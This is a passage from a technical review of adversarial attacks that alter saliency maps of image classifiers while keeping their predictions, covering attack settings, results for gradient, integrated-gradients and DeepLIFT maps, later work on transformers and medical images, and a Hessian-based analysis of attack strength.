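### The label as a filter

The procedure uses the label only in step 6. $D$ has no term for the label, so its derivative does not steer the search away from images that the network would classify differently. The procedure relies on the label usually staying the same under a perturbation chosen for another purpose.

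The predicted label can change during the search and later change back. Pictures with a changed label don't qualify as results, but the search continues from them. If the program computes the map for whichever class currently scores highest, as the definition of the map suggests, then $D$ also jumps when the label changes, because the map now describes a different class. Fixing the class at the start avoids this. If no picture among $x^1, \dots, x^P$ keeps the original label, the algorithm specifies no result. A program can count this as a failed attack or return the original picture, but leaving these cases out of the average will make the attack look stronger than it is.

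The filter also doesn't check confidence, so it can accept a gap like the one between the two "hay" pictures. An attacker who wants to keep the whole output the same can include in the objective a penalty for changing it. Wang and colleagues describe one such attack, the "manipulate" attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, which steers the map toward a chosen target while also favoring similar network outputs on the original and altered pictures. The penalty leaves the attacker less freedom, because each step must now both change the map and preserve the output.

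### The first step of the mass-center attack

The mass-center attack maximizes a distance that has no derivative at the original image, where the published algorithm starts. If the software substitutes zero for the derivative, its sign is also zero, so the image doesn't change in the first iteration or in the 299 that follow. Squaring the distance doesn't help, because the derivative of the squared distance is zero at that point.

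The algorithm gives no rule for this case, so a replication has to choose one. Related searches usually use a random start. For example, *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) begins its search for perturbed training pictures by adding a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each pixel. Another option is to use the first step to move the center in one fixed direction, such as to the right, because a single coordinate of the center is a weighted sum with an ordinary derivative. Either choice can affect where the center ends up, so two correct implementations may produce somewhat different displacements for the same picture.

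### Why the search runs on a softplus copy

A second obstacle affects both attacks. Each neuron in a ReLU network is either on, passing its input through, or off. While the same neurons stay on, the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the gradient is constant and the Hessian is zero. Multiplying any $v$ by the Hessian therefore gives zero, and step 4 leaves the picture unchanged.

The saliency map of a ReLU network changes only in jumps as the input image changes, each time a neuron switches on or off. Rank correlation also changes only in jumps, which rules it out as an objective.

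Ghorbani and colleagues get around it by computing the derivative on a copy of the network in which softplus, a smooth curve, replaces every ReLU. Singh and colleagues, who make the same substitution when they train networks, write the curve with a sharpness parameter $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The first derivative of softplus is $\sigma(\beta z) = 1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, whereas the ReLU's derivative jumps. Its second derivative is $\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,(1-\sigma(\beta z))$, which is positive everywhere.

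| β | Largest gap between softplus and ReLU | Second derivative at z = 0 | Second derivative at z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 12.5 | 0.0000000007 |

A large $\beta$ keeps the copy close to the original network, but its curvature is concentrated in a narrow band around each threshold, and neurons outside the band contribute almost nothing to the search. A small $\beta$ spreads the curvature out, but the copy may then give different scores and maps from the original. Singh and colleagues used $\beta = 50$. Ghorbani and colleagues specify softplus in their algorithm but don't give a value for $\beta$.

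The attacker uses the copy only to find the perturbation, then gives the perturbed picture to the original ReLU network, whose map has to change. Ghorbani and colleagues report that pictures found this way are effective against the original. Wang and colleagues recount a finding by Dombrowski and colleagues that suggests why. For networks with one hidden layer and a suitable $\beta$, the gradient of the softplus version approximates the average gradient of the ReLU version over many slightly noisy versions of the input. For a single neuron, $\sigma(\beta z)$ is exactly the probability that the neuron would be on if random noise from a logistic distribution of scale $1/\beta$ were added to $z$. The copy's derivative therefore starts to change before the picture reaches a switch, which guides the search toward switches that would alter the map.

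The match isn't perfect, though, so the picture with the largest $D$ on the copy may not have the largest $D$ on the original, and the two networks might label it differently. Step 6 therefore checks both $D$ and the label on the original network, which requires only the map and no second derivatives.

Attacking a map of the class probability, instead of the pre-softmax score, would be another way to obtain second derivatives, because the softmax is itself curved. Wang and colleagues use this curvature in a defense. In a ReLU network, the Hessian of the usual training loss is

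$$H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

where the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores and $p$ holds the class probabilities. It would be of little use to an attacker when the network is confident. At a probability of 99.9%, the entry for the predicted class in the middle matrix is $0.999 \times 0.001$, or about 0.001, and the other entries are no larger.

### What differs for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

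In a note to their algorithm, Ghorbani and colleagues state that the derivative of $D$ is zero in ReLU networks, without distinguishing between the three saliency methods. Judging by the formulas, this seems true for the simple gradient but not for the other two. The following calculation is based only on those formulas and not on an experiment.

The IG score of a pixel is the product of its distance from the reference, $x_i - x'_i$, and the average gradient along the line, $A_i$. By the product rule,

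$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{IG}_i}{\partial x_i} = A_i + (x_i - x'_i)\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial x_i}$$

When a program computes $A_i$ as a sum over $M$ points in a ReLU network, each point's gradient is locally constant, so the second term is zero. The first term remains, so an attacker can lower a pixel's importance by moving its value toward the reference, even without a softplus copy. With a budget of 8, this lowers the raw score of a pixel 100 levels from its reference value by at most 8%. The score of a pixel 4 levels away can drop to zero, or triple if the attacker moves its value away from the reference. Larger changes require changing $A_i$, and softplus still helps the search do that.

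The derivative of the sum can also be misleading. For the earlier toy function, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the exact IG score stays at 1 for every $x$ above 1. At $x=2$, the five-point sum is 0.8 and its derivative is 0.4, which suggests that raising $x$ will raise the importance. The sum does rise, reaching 1.0 just below $x = 2.5$, but then one of the five points passes the kink and the sum drops to 0.5. The derivative doesn't account for these drops. With $M = 100$, each drop near $x=2$ is only about 0.02, but twenty times as many points can cause one.

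DeepLIFT's multipliers are ratios of changes, and some of these ratios vary smoothly in a ReLU network. For the neuron $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ with reference 0, the multiplier is $(x-10)/x$ when $x$ is above 10, so it equals 0.167 at $x = 12$ and 0.231 at $x = 13$. A neuron's multiplier is always 1 if the neuron is on for both the reference and the input, and always 0 if it is off for both. So only neurons that are on for one and off for the other give the attacker a direction. The final scores also contain the factor $x_i - x'_i$, as in IG.

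Whether softplus is strictly necessary can thus depend on implementation details. For example, Wang and colleagues multiplied the simple gradient by the input before attacking it, and that product has a nonzero derivative on a ReLU network for the same reason IG does.

### What the search costs

For the simple gradient, each iteration computes the gradient of the class score and then makes another backward pass through that computation. Each of these takes a small multiple of the time needed to classify the picture, so a run of 300 iterations takes little compute compared with training a network. DeepLIFT needs about the same amount, since the attack computes the activations for the reference only once.

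IG multiplies the work by the number of points on the line. With $M = 100$, each iteration computes 100 gradients and then differentiates through all of them, so a full run of 300 iterations takes 30,000 gradients, plus the second differentiation through each. Ghorbani and colleagues tested 512 ImageNet pictures. If every iteration used all 100 points, attacking all the pictures at one budget would have required about 15 million gradients, again with a second differentiation through each. IG also needs more memory, because software that differentiates the whole sum at once has to hold the intermediate values for 100 copies of the picture. Processing the points in batches avoids this but doesn't reduce the computation.

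Computing time matters most when the attack runs inside a training loop. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained networks on pictures perturbed to change their IG maps. Searching for those pictures took more time than any other part of training. They used at most 10 points on the line during the search, compared with 50 when updating the network's weights. They also suspected that the second derivatives become numerically unstable in deep networks. An attacker faces the same trade-off, since using fewer points makes each step faster but bases it on a rougher approximation of the map the victim will see.

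Attacking the simple gradient takes much less computation than attacking IG, so Wang and colleagues considered whether a perturbation made for the simple gradient would also disturb IG. This question belongs with attacks that have limited access.

### Settings in later papers

Later researchers have mostly kept the loop but shortened it. The table's ImageNet row gives the settings of Ghorbani and colleagues. The other rows give the settings Chen, Wu and colleagues used to test their networks' IG maps on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and flowers. All values are on the 0–255 scale.

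| Pictures | Budget ε | Step α | Iterations P | k | Steps to reach the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 8 | 0.5 | 300 | 1,000 | 16 |
| MNIST | 76.5 | 2.55 | 100 | 200 | 30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 25.5 | 2.55 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| GTSRB | 8 | 1 | 50 | 100 | 8 |
| Flower | 8 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 8 |

Singh and colleagues reused the settings in the last two rows and applied the GTSRB settings to CIFAR-10 and to SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Those settings are 50 steps of 1/255 with a budget of 8/255, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues also ran 50 iterations, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and used 50 points for IG, which makes 2,500 gradients per picture, a twelfth of the original number. They set $k$ to 20, 80 and 1,000 for pictures of increasing size, which keeps the top $k$ at about 2% of the pixels.

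Chen, Wu and colleagues and Singh and colleagues describe their attack as the top-k attack with Kendall's rank correlation as $D$. Rank correlation can't supply the derivative in step 3, so the top-k sum probably directs the steps and the correlation selects the best picture at the end. This would make the selection stricter than in the original procedure, because the attacker would keep the picture that scores worst on the same measure that each paper reports.

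Chen, Wu and colleagues also found that repeating the attack on the same picture gave different results. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the last digits of the result. The sign function magnifies these differences, because a rounding error can flip the sign of a derivative that is almost zero. With $\alpha = 1$, the pixel then ends the step two levels away from where it would have been. The team therefore ran the attack three times on every picture and kept the run with the lowest correlation. A single or shorter run may miss a perturbation that a longer search would find, so maps that survive it may be less stable than their scores suggest.

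## How far the maps changed for gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

For their main experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues used a public, pretrained copy of SqueezeNet and randomly drew 512 ImageNet test images that it classifies correctly. For each image they computed a simple gradient map, an IG map and a DeepLIFT map, then perturbed the image by up to 8 gray levels and computed the maps again. They tried the top-k attack, the mass-center attack and a random sign perturbation, which adds +ε or −ε to each pixel at random.

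The random perturbation is a fair baseline in size because it changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, while an optimized perturbation can change some pixels by less. If the attacks change the maps more, it must be because of which pixels they raise and which they lower.

### The results on ImageNet

Ghorbani and colleagues plot the averages for each method against the budget. They describe the pattern mostly in words but give one figure for overlap. With random signs at ε = 8, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stay in the top 1,000 on average for each of the three methods.

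| Measure | Random signs | The two attacks | Most stable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1,000 intersection | Under 30% at ε = 8 | Far lower than with random signs, about equal for both attacks | IG |
| Rank correlation | Significant drop | Far lower than with random signs, about equal for both attacks | IG |
| Center of mass | Overall shape of the map survives | Mass-center attack moves it further than the top-k attack | IG |

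Sampling error is small here. An overlap lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation across pictures can't exceed 0.5, and the average over 512 pictures is accurate to within about 4 percentage points at worst. But the sample leaves out every picture that SqueezeNet gets wrong, and a developer may most want to inspect the maps for those pictures.

Even random sign noise, which isn't optimized to change the maps, pushes more than 700 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels out of the top 1,000. Yet Ghorbani and colleagues also report that this noise doesn't substantially change the global shape of the maps, and that only local pockets of high scores are sensitive to it. Both observations can be true if most of the displaced pixels are replaced by others nearby, but whether that amounts to a different explanation is disputed. The optimized attacks change the maps significantly with much smaller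 perturbations, even at ε = 2, which is under 1% of the pixel range.

The mass-center attack produces the largest displacement, as expected, since that is what it maximizes. It also lowers the overlap in leading pixels about as much as the top-k attack does, even though only the top-k attack targets those pixels directly. Moving the center a long way apparently requires reducing importance in the region where most of it sits, and that region contains most of the leading pixels. The top-k attack doesn't control where the importance goes next, so some of it can end up close to where it started. In the authors' judgment, the maps also look most different after the mass-center attack.

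### Why integrated gradients was the hardest to disrupt

IG was the most robust method under random sign perturbations as well as under the attacks. The derivative of the IG sum can mislead an attacker, as the toy function showed, which makes the search for an attack harder. But a random perturbation involves no search, so at least some of IG's stability must come from the map itself.

Averaging over a path is one plausible source. When the attacker adds $\delta$ to the picture, the gradient at the picture changes by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian. But the reference input stays where it is, so a point at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line moves by only $\alpha\delta$. To a first approximation, the average gradient changes by

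$$\int_0^1 \alpha\, H\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,\delta\; d\alpha$$

If the Hessian were the same along the whole line, this would be exactly half the change in the simple gradient. In a deep network the Hessian varies, so the contributions from different points partly cancel. If the terms $H\delta$ at 100 points had equal length but unrelated directions, their weighted average would be only about 6% as long as the change in the simple gradient.

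That estimate overstates the benefit of averaging, because the gradients can cancel too. If the 100 gradients were equally unrelated, their average would be a tenth as long as one of them. A change of about 6% of one gradient's length would then be a relative change of 58%, slightly worse than the 50% from a constant Hessian. Averaging does much better than that only if the gradients along the line agree with one another more than their changes do. These are idealized estimates, not measurements of SqueezeNet.

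The other plausible source is the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which multiplies the average gradient. For ImageNet, Ghorbani and colleagues used a reference of one flat color, the mean of each color channel, so very bright and very dark pixels have a large factor regardless of the network. Suppose one pixel is 100 levels from the reference and another is 10 levels from it. Even if an attacker uses the whole budget to bring these two distances closer together, the first pixel's factor is still about five times the second's (92 against 18).

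This factor can keep a ranking partly stable even when the gradients have changed completely. An attacker might, for example, replace every average gradient with an unrelated one and leave the input factors alone. If the logarithms of the two factors are independent across pixels and normally distributed with equal variance, the old and new maps would have a Spearman's $\rho$ of about 0.48, which looks like moderate stability.

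So the input factor could explain much of IG's advantage over the simple gradient, which has no such factor. It can't explain IG's advantage over DeepLIFT, whose scores contain the same factor with the same reference. DeepLIFT also does some averaging, since a neuron's multiplier under the Rescale rule is its average slope between its reference value and its current value. But DeepLIFT averages one neuron at a time and then multiplies the results through the layers, where small changes can compound. That may be why it was less stable than IG, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

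Sarpong and Commey mark IG and DeepLIFT as fully continuous in the input and the plain gradient as only partly continuous. This is consistent with the low stability of the simple gradient in ReLU networks, but their classification again puts IG and DeepLIFT in the same class. A continuous map can still change steeply, so continuity alone does not guarantee that the map will change little under a perturbation of 8 gray levels.

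Tests that included a larger network give reason for caution about IG's path averaging. Wang and colleagues attacked maps of 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a pretrained ResNet-50, and of 500 pictures each from CIFAR-10 and a flower collection on the smaller ResNet-20. They averaged each similarity measure over the pictures at each of four attack budgets, then took the area under the resulting curve with the budget on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counted equally. On most measures, the simple gradient and IG were both less stable than methods that average gradients over random copies of the picture, so averaging along the line to a reference evidently protects a map less than averaging around the picture.

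### Chance overlap and the CIFAR-10 results

An overlap of 30%, or 300 of the top 1,000 pixels, would be about fifteen times what two unrelated maps would share by chance. SqueezeNet's usual input has 227 × 227 = 51,529 pixels. If each pixel has one score, two unrelated rankings share on average $1000/51529$ of their top 1,000, which is 1.9%, or about 19 pixels. (At 224 × 224, another common size, the figure is 2.0%.) Random signs disturb the ranking badly but preserve a good deal of the original order.

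On CIFAR-10, with the top 100 of 32 × 32 pixels, unrelated maps share $100/1024$, or 9.8%, so the same 30% overlap would be only three times chance. One way to put the two on a common scale is to subtract the chance overlap and divide by the most that could remain:

$$\frac{\text{overlap} - k/d}{1 - k/d}$$

This formula converts a raw overlap of 30% to 0.29 on ImageNet and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. The difference between the datasets matters more near the chance level, since an overlap of 10% is barely above chance on CIFAR-10 but about five times chance on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by scaling $k$ with image size.

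Ghorbani and colleagues trained their own CIFAR-10 network, with six convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. It reached a test accuracy of 73%. They used the pixel-by-pixel mean of the dataset's images as the reference instead of a flat color. The results followed the same pattern as on ImageNet. The two attacks did about equally well on rank correlation and top-100 intersection, and both beat random signs. The mass-center attack moved the center furthest, and IG was again the most robust of the three methods.

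They also found the CIFAR-10 pictures more robust than the ImageNet ones, and connected this with their theoretical argument that fragility grows with the number of input features. The evidence for that connection is weaker than it looks. Raw overlap makes CIFAR-10 look more robust because its chance level is higher. Displacement in pixels does too, because CIFAR-10 pictures are only a seventh as wide, so a shift of 3 pixels corresponds to about 21 on ImageNet. Rank correlation avoids this problem because its chance value is zero for both datasets. However, the two datasets were tested on different networks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of picture size from that of architecture or training. Training one architecture on the same photographs at two resolutions would be a better test.

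### Deep Taylor Decomposition and influence functions

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested a fourth saliency method, Deep Taylor Decomposition, on 100 pictures. Like DeepLIFT, it passes the class score backward layer by layer, but it divides the score at each neuron using a linear approximation of that neuron and needs no reference picture. If the results vary equally, an average over 100 pictures has more than twice the sampling error of an average over 512. A small difference between this method and the other three would therefore be weak evidence that the methods differ.

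Their experiment on influence functions, which rank training examples instead of pixels, shows that random noise harms some kinds of ranking more than others. They retrained the last layer of an Inception v3 network on 1,000 images to tell roses from sunflowers, then perturbed 200 test images. After an optimized perturbation with ε = 8, an average of 2 of the 5 most influential training images stayed in the top 5, and the influences before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random-sign perturbations with ε of about 10 reduced the rank correlation only to 0.8 and generally left the leading images in place. The network's confidence changed by less than 1% on average with random signs and by less than 5% with the optimized perturbation, even at the largest budget.

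Two images in common out of five is still far more than the 0.025 expected by chance. The top of a ranking can therefore change less than the ranking as a whole. In saliency maps under random noise, by contrast, the top pixels change while the broad shape remains.

### Vision transformers

SqueezeNet dates from 2016. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of square patches, have since replaced convolutional networks for much of their work. They usually use GELU, a smooth activation function, so an attacker who wants second derivatives doesn't need to make a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, as a ReLU network requires.

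*eXIAA* (2025) comes closest to repeating the original comparison. It tests gradient maps, IG and DeepLIFT SHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT that uses several reference inputs, on a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a transformer (ViT-B/16). The attack inserts highly scored features into the image at an adjustable strength, without following a gradient. The maps changed more on the transformer than on ResNet-18, while the transformer's confidence in its original prediction changed less. Both differences favor an attacker who wants to change the map but not the output. The change in the maps grew quickly with the first inserted features and then leveled off.

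Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked three sizes of CLIP, a transformer-based model that matches pictures with text. Their maps score each patch by how similar its internal representation is to that of a text label. They did not use gradient maps, which they consider unstable on vision transformers. Their attack is targeted, shifting the heat map toward a chosen concept, such as "ground" in a picture of a bench. It also limits the number of altered pixels instead of the change to each one, so its results can't be compared with those at ε = 8.

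They measure overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the number of patches in both top groups divided by the number in either. This gives lower values than top-k intersection for the same maps. If the two groups share a fraction $s$ of their members, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{s}{2-s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1+\mathrm{IoU}}$$

The table converts the published values.

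| Pictures | IoU across the three models | Share of top patches that survive | Largest change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 62–71% | 0.004 |
| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 71–76% | below 0.001 |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 84–93% | below 0.001 |

Babadi and Karimipour describe the manipulation as substantial and consistent. That overstates the change on Flickr30k, where 93% of one model's leading patches stayed in the top group. Even on ImageNet, well over half survived an optimized attack, whereas fewer than 30% of SqueezeNet's leading pixels survived random sign perturbations. But this doesn't make CLIP's maps more trustworthy, because they have only 7 × 7 patches. Each score pools a large area, and two unrelated maps would share much more of their top group by chance than pixel maps would. If the group had 10 patches, for example, the chance overlap would be 20%.

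Attention weights, which set how much each patch draws on every other patch, are another common source of heat maps for transformers. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a reproduction of work by Hu and colleagues, reran the original demonstration of attention maps under adversarial perturbation with the same settings and got nearly identical heat maps. This confirms that the result is repeatable but doesn't show how common it is. In the reproduction's classification test, on part of the original data, the attack radius mattered less than Hu and colleagues had found, though the order of the methods stayed the same.

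*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* gives a theoretical reason to expect attention maps to behave differently from gradient maps. A softmax makes the attention weights add up to one, and their entropy measures how evenly a layer spreads them. The proof concerns the lowest entropy a layer can reach. An attacker can change little if the layer must always spread its attention almost evenly, and more if it can concentrate on a few patches. This limit doesn't depend on the network's curvature, which governs how fast gradient maps change.

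The same paper's experiments on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 suggest another reason not to generalize from one pretrained SqueezeNet. The paper notes that the stability of both kinds of map depends heavily on training choices, such as the learning rate, and that researchers seldom report this. Two copies of one architecture with similar accuracy could therefore produce quite different curves under the same attack.

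### Medical images

The pathology example that motivates the attack has less direct evidence than the results on photographs. Like Ghorbani and colleagues, Babadi and Karimipour argue from a medical case but experiment on everyday pictures. In their example, an attacker moves the heat map of a chest X-ray away from the lung region that shows pneumonia.

*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* compares saliency maps before and after an attack on chest X-rays, close-up photographs of skin lesions, and optical coherence tomography scans. On a relatively small network, CBR-LargeT, the maps hardly changed and stayed concentrated on the regions of interest, while the maps of the larger ResNet-50 spread over regions irrelevant to the disease. However, the attack was designed to change the diagnosis. The map ought to change when the attack succeeds, because it then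 describes a different class. A stable map after a failed attack shows only that this perturbation, which was not designed to disturb the map, did not disturb it.

More recent medical papers mostly repeat results from photographs. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a review, warns that small perturbations can alter explanations in ways that are hard to detect. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, cites the sensitivity of saliency maps to imperceptible changes as a reason to doubt their reliability. The warnings are reasonable, but medical scans differ from ImageNet photographs in contrast, texture and number of classes, any of which could make the maps more or less stable. A convincing test would perturb scans to change a diagnostic network's saliency map without changing its diagnosis, then measure how often the highlighted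 region leaves the lesion.

### Whether the change can be arbitrarily large

Sarpong and Commey state the original finding more strongly in their 2026 taxonomy. They write that a small perturbation can leave the class score nearly unchanged while changing the map by at least $C$, where $C$ "can be made arbitrarily large". They attribute this to constructions by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues, and say they don't prove it themselves.

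For the maps in the original experiment, the claim can't be right. Those maps have no negative scores and add up to one, which limits the Euclidean distance between any two of them:

$$\|R - R'\|_2^2 = \|R\|_2^2 + \|R'\|_2^2 - 2\,R\cdot R' \;\le\; 2$$

The distance therefore never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and it reaches that value only if all the importance is on one pixel before the attack and on a different one after it. Overlap can't go below 0, rank correlation can't go below −1, and the center of a 227 × 227 map can't move more than about 320 pixels, the distance between opposite corners.

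Without normalization, the claim depends on whether the network is fixed. A given ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, each with a constant gradient, so the largest difference between two of its gradients is finite. If the network can be chosen freely, that difference has no limit. For example, a ReLU network can exactly represent a zigzag function of one variable with teeth of height ε and slopes of $C$ and $-C$. Moving from one side of a tooth to the other changes the score by at most ε but changes the derivative by $2C$, and $C$ can be arbitrarily large. The normalized map of this function never changes, because its only feature always has all the importance.

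For a smooth network, Wang and colleagues give a more useful limit. To a first approximation, moving the picture a distance $r$ changes the gradient by at most $r$ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian at that picture. How much an attacker can change the gradient therefore depends on the network and the picture.

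## Why optimized perturbations disrupt the ranking more than random noise

The Hessian $H$ of the class score gives an estimate of how much an attacker gains by choosing which pixels to raise and which to lower, instead of leaving the signs to chance. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the gradient changes by

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

Ghorbani and colleagues start from this expansion. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $H$ is zero and no perturbation can change the map, so an attack on the map can work only if the score has curvature. How much the curvature changes the map depends on the direction of $\delta$.

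### Random signs and aligned signs

Write a random sign perturbation as $\delta = \varepsilon s$, where each entry of $s$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Entry $i$ of $H\delta$ is $\varepsilon\sum_j H_{ij}s_j$. When we square this and average over the random signs, the products $s_js_k$ of two different signs average to zero and only the squares remain:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|H\delta\|_2^2 = \varepsilon^2\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}^2 = \varepsilon^2\|H\|_F^2$$

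The Frobenius norm $\|H\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so random signs typically change the gradient by about $\varepsilon\|H\|_F$ in length. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) use the same identity to estimate the Frobenius norm, by multiplying $H$ by random vectors and averaging the squared lengths of the results. This takes two backward passes per vector. Their vectors have normally distributed entries, but random signs would work equally well.

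An attacker who knows $H$ can do better. Let $\lambda_1$ be the eigenvalue of largest size and $v_1$ its eigenvector, scaled to length 1. Give every pixel the sign of its entry in $v_1$, so that $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(v_1)$. The part of $H\delta$ that points along $v_1$ is then $\lambda_1 v_1\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\lambda_1\|v_1\|_1$, where $\|v_1\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries. The whole vector is at least as long as this part:

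$$\|H\delta\|_2 \ge \varepsilon\,|\lambda_1|\,\|v_1\|_1$$

Dividing the second estimate by the first gives the attacker's advantage:

$$\frac{\text{aligned}}{\text{random}} \gtrsim \frac{|\lambda_1|\,\|v_1\|_1}{\|H\|_F} = \frac{\|v_1\|_1}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n = \frac{\|H\|_F^2}{\lambda_1^2}$$

Because $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, $n$ is roughly the number of directions that share the curvature. It is 1 if all the curvature is in one direction and $d$ if every direction has the same amount. The numerator depends on how widely $v_1$ is spread over the pixels. It is 1 if $v_1$ has a single nonzero entry, $\sqrt d$ if all entries are equally large, and about $0.8\sqrt d$ if the entries look like draws from a normal distribution. So the advantage grows with the square root of the number of pixel values and shrinks as the curvature spreads over more directions.

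The table assumes the normal case. A SqueezeNet input of 227 × 227 pixels in three channels has 154,587 values, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

| Pixel values | One direction carries all curvature (n = 1) | Squared Frobenius norm 100 times the squared top eigenvalue (n = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 154,587 | 314 | 31 |
| 3,072 | 44 | 4.4 |

These figures are illustrations, not measurements. Ghorbani and colleagues report neither $n$ nor $\|v_1\|_1$ for their networks.

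A perturbation that moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ has length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so by the eigenvalue limit from Wang and colleagues it can change the gradient by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,|\lambda_1|$. The advantage over random signs therefore never exceeds $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 393 or 39 in the first row. If $H$ were a multiple of the identity, $n$ would equal $d$ and the attacker would have no advantage, since every pattern of signs would change the gradient by the same amount.

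Keeping the best of many random perturbations is no substitute for knowing $H$. Wang and colleagues object to a robustness measure based on random sampling because, in a space as large as ImageNet's, a sample will seldom contain the worst case. If the entries of $v_1$ are roughly normally distributed, the alignment $v_1\cdot s$ of a random sign pattern is typically about 1, and the best of a thousand patterns reaches about 3.3, while the aligned pattern reaches 314. The chance that a random pattern reaches even half that value is below $10^{-5000}$.

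### Two weak points of the estimate

The expansion holds for small steps, and a budget of 8 isn't obviously small. A perturbation of 8 gray levels on 154,587 values has a length of about 3,100, and the Hessian at the original picture may be a poor estimate of the curvature that far away. Dombrowski and colleagues give an exact version, which writes the change in the gradient as an integral of the Hessian along a path from the original picture to the perturbed one. $H$ in the expansion then becomes the average Hessian over that path. The comparison above still gives the right idea, but its numbers describe this average instead of the Hessian at the original picture.

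The gradient of a ReLU network changes only in jumps, so Dombrowski and colleagues treat the second derivative of ReLU as an infinitely narrow spike at the threshold, which turns the integral into a sum of these jumps. In practice, $H$ can be the Hessian of the attacker's copy of the network, which uses softplus in place of ReLU.

How widely curvature spreads across directions in real networks is partly known, but for a different function, the training loss. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) studies attacks on the label, so it uses the Hessian of that loss with respect to the pixels. It computes "curvature profiles", the sorted eigenvalues of this Hessian, and averages them over 100 random test pictures.

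Those profiles can't substitute for the class score's. In the formula that Wang and colleagues use for the loss of a ReLU network, the matrix between the two gradient factors has one row per class and a rank of at most the number of classes minus one. On CIFAR-10, the loss can therefore curve in at most nine directions at any image, regardless of the class scores. A small $n$ for the loss would reflect the softmax and leave $n$ for the class score unknown. We could measure $n$ for the class score on a softplus network with the same tools, using random vectors to estimate the Frobenius norm and repeated multiplication by $H$ to find the top eigenvalue.

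### One neuron isn't enough

Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the role of dimension with the simplest curved model, a single neuron:

$$S = g(w\cdot x)$$

Its gradient is $g'(w\cdot x)\,w$ and its Hessian is $g''(w\cdot x)\,ww^\top$, which has one curved direction, $w$. The relative change in the importance of feature $i$ is

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \frac{w_i\,(w\cdot\delta)\,g''(w\cdot x)}{w_i\,g'(w\cdot x)} = \frac{(w\cdot\delta)\,g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

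With $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, $w\cdot\delta$ equals $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. If $\|w\|_2$ stays fixed while the number of inputs $d$ grows, $\|w\|_1$ can grow like $\sqrt d$, and the relative change grows with it. By this argument, images with more pixels have more fragile maps.

The argument needs $g'$ and $g''$ not to depend on $d$, and Ghorbani and colleagues justify this by saying that preprocessing and weight decay generally keep the lengths of $x$ and $w$ fixed. Fixing the length of $x$ fits badly with a fixed budget ε, because a larger picture with the same total length must have smaller pixel values, which makes the same ε a larger fraction of each. Real pictures use the range from 0 to 255 at every resolution. The argument can still hold if $w\cdot x$ stays moderate for another reason, for instance because positive and negative weights mostly cancel over the picture,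 but that assumption would then need justification. The ratio between aligned and random perturbations doesn't depend on these assumptions, since both use the same picture and the same ε.

A more serious problem is that $w_i$ cancels, so every feature's importance changes by the same factor. The normalized map and the ranking therefore stay the same. This holds even without the approximation, because the normalized score is $|w_j|/\sum_i|w_i|$ for every picture at which $g'$ isn't zero. The model shows how dimension can magnify a change in the raw gradient, but it can't explain a change in ranking.

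Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge a second limit. The direction that changes the map most, $\mathrm{sign}(w)$, also changes the score most, so nobody could attack this model's explanation without changing its prediction.

The companion calculation for influence functions seems to leave out a term. It gives the same expression for each parameter's share in the loss gradient, so it would have the same defect if taken literally. But the loss gradient with respect to $w_i$ contains the factor $x_i$, which the perturbation also changes, and this adds $\delta_i/x_i$ to the relative change. That term differs between parameters, so a perturbation can reorder the influential training examples even for one neuron.

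### Two hidden units

With two units the gradient is a mixture of two weight vectors, and a perturbation can change the proportions. Take 10,000 features and

$$S = \tfrac12\big(u_1^2 + u_2^2\big)$$

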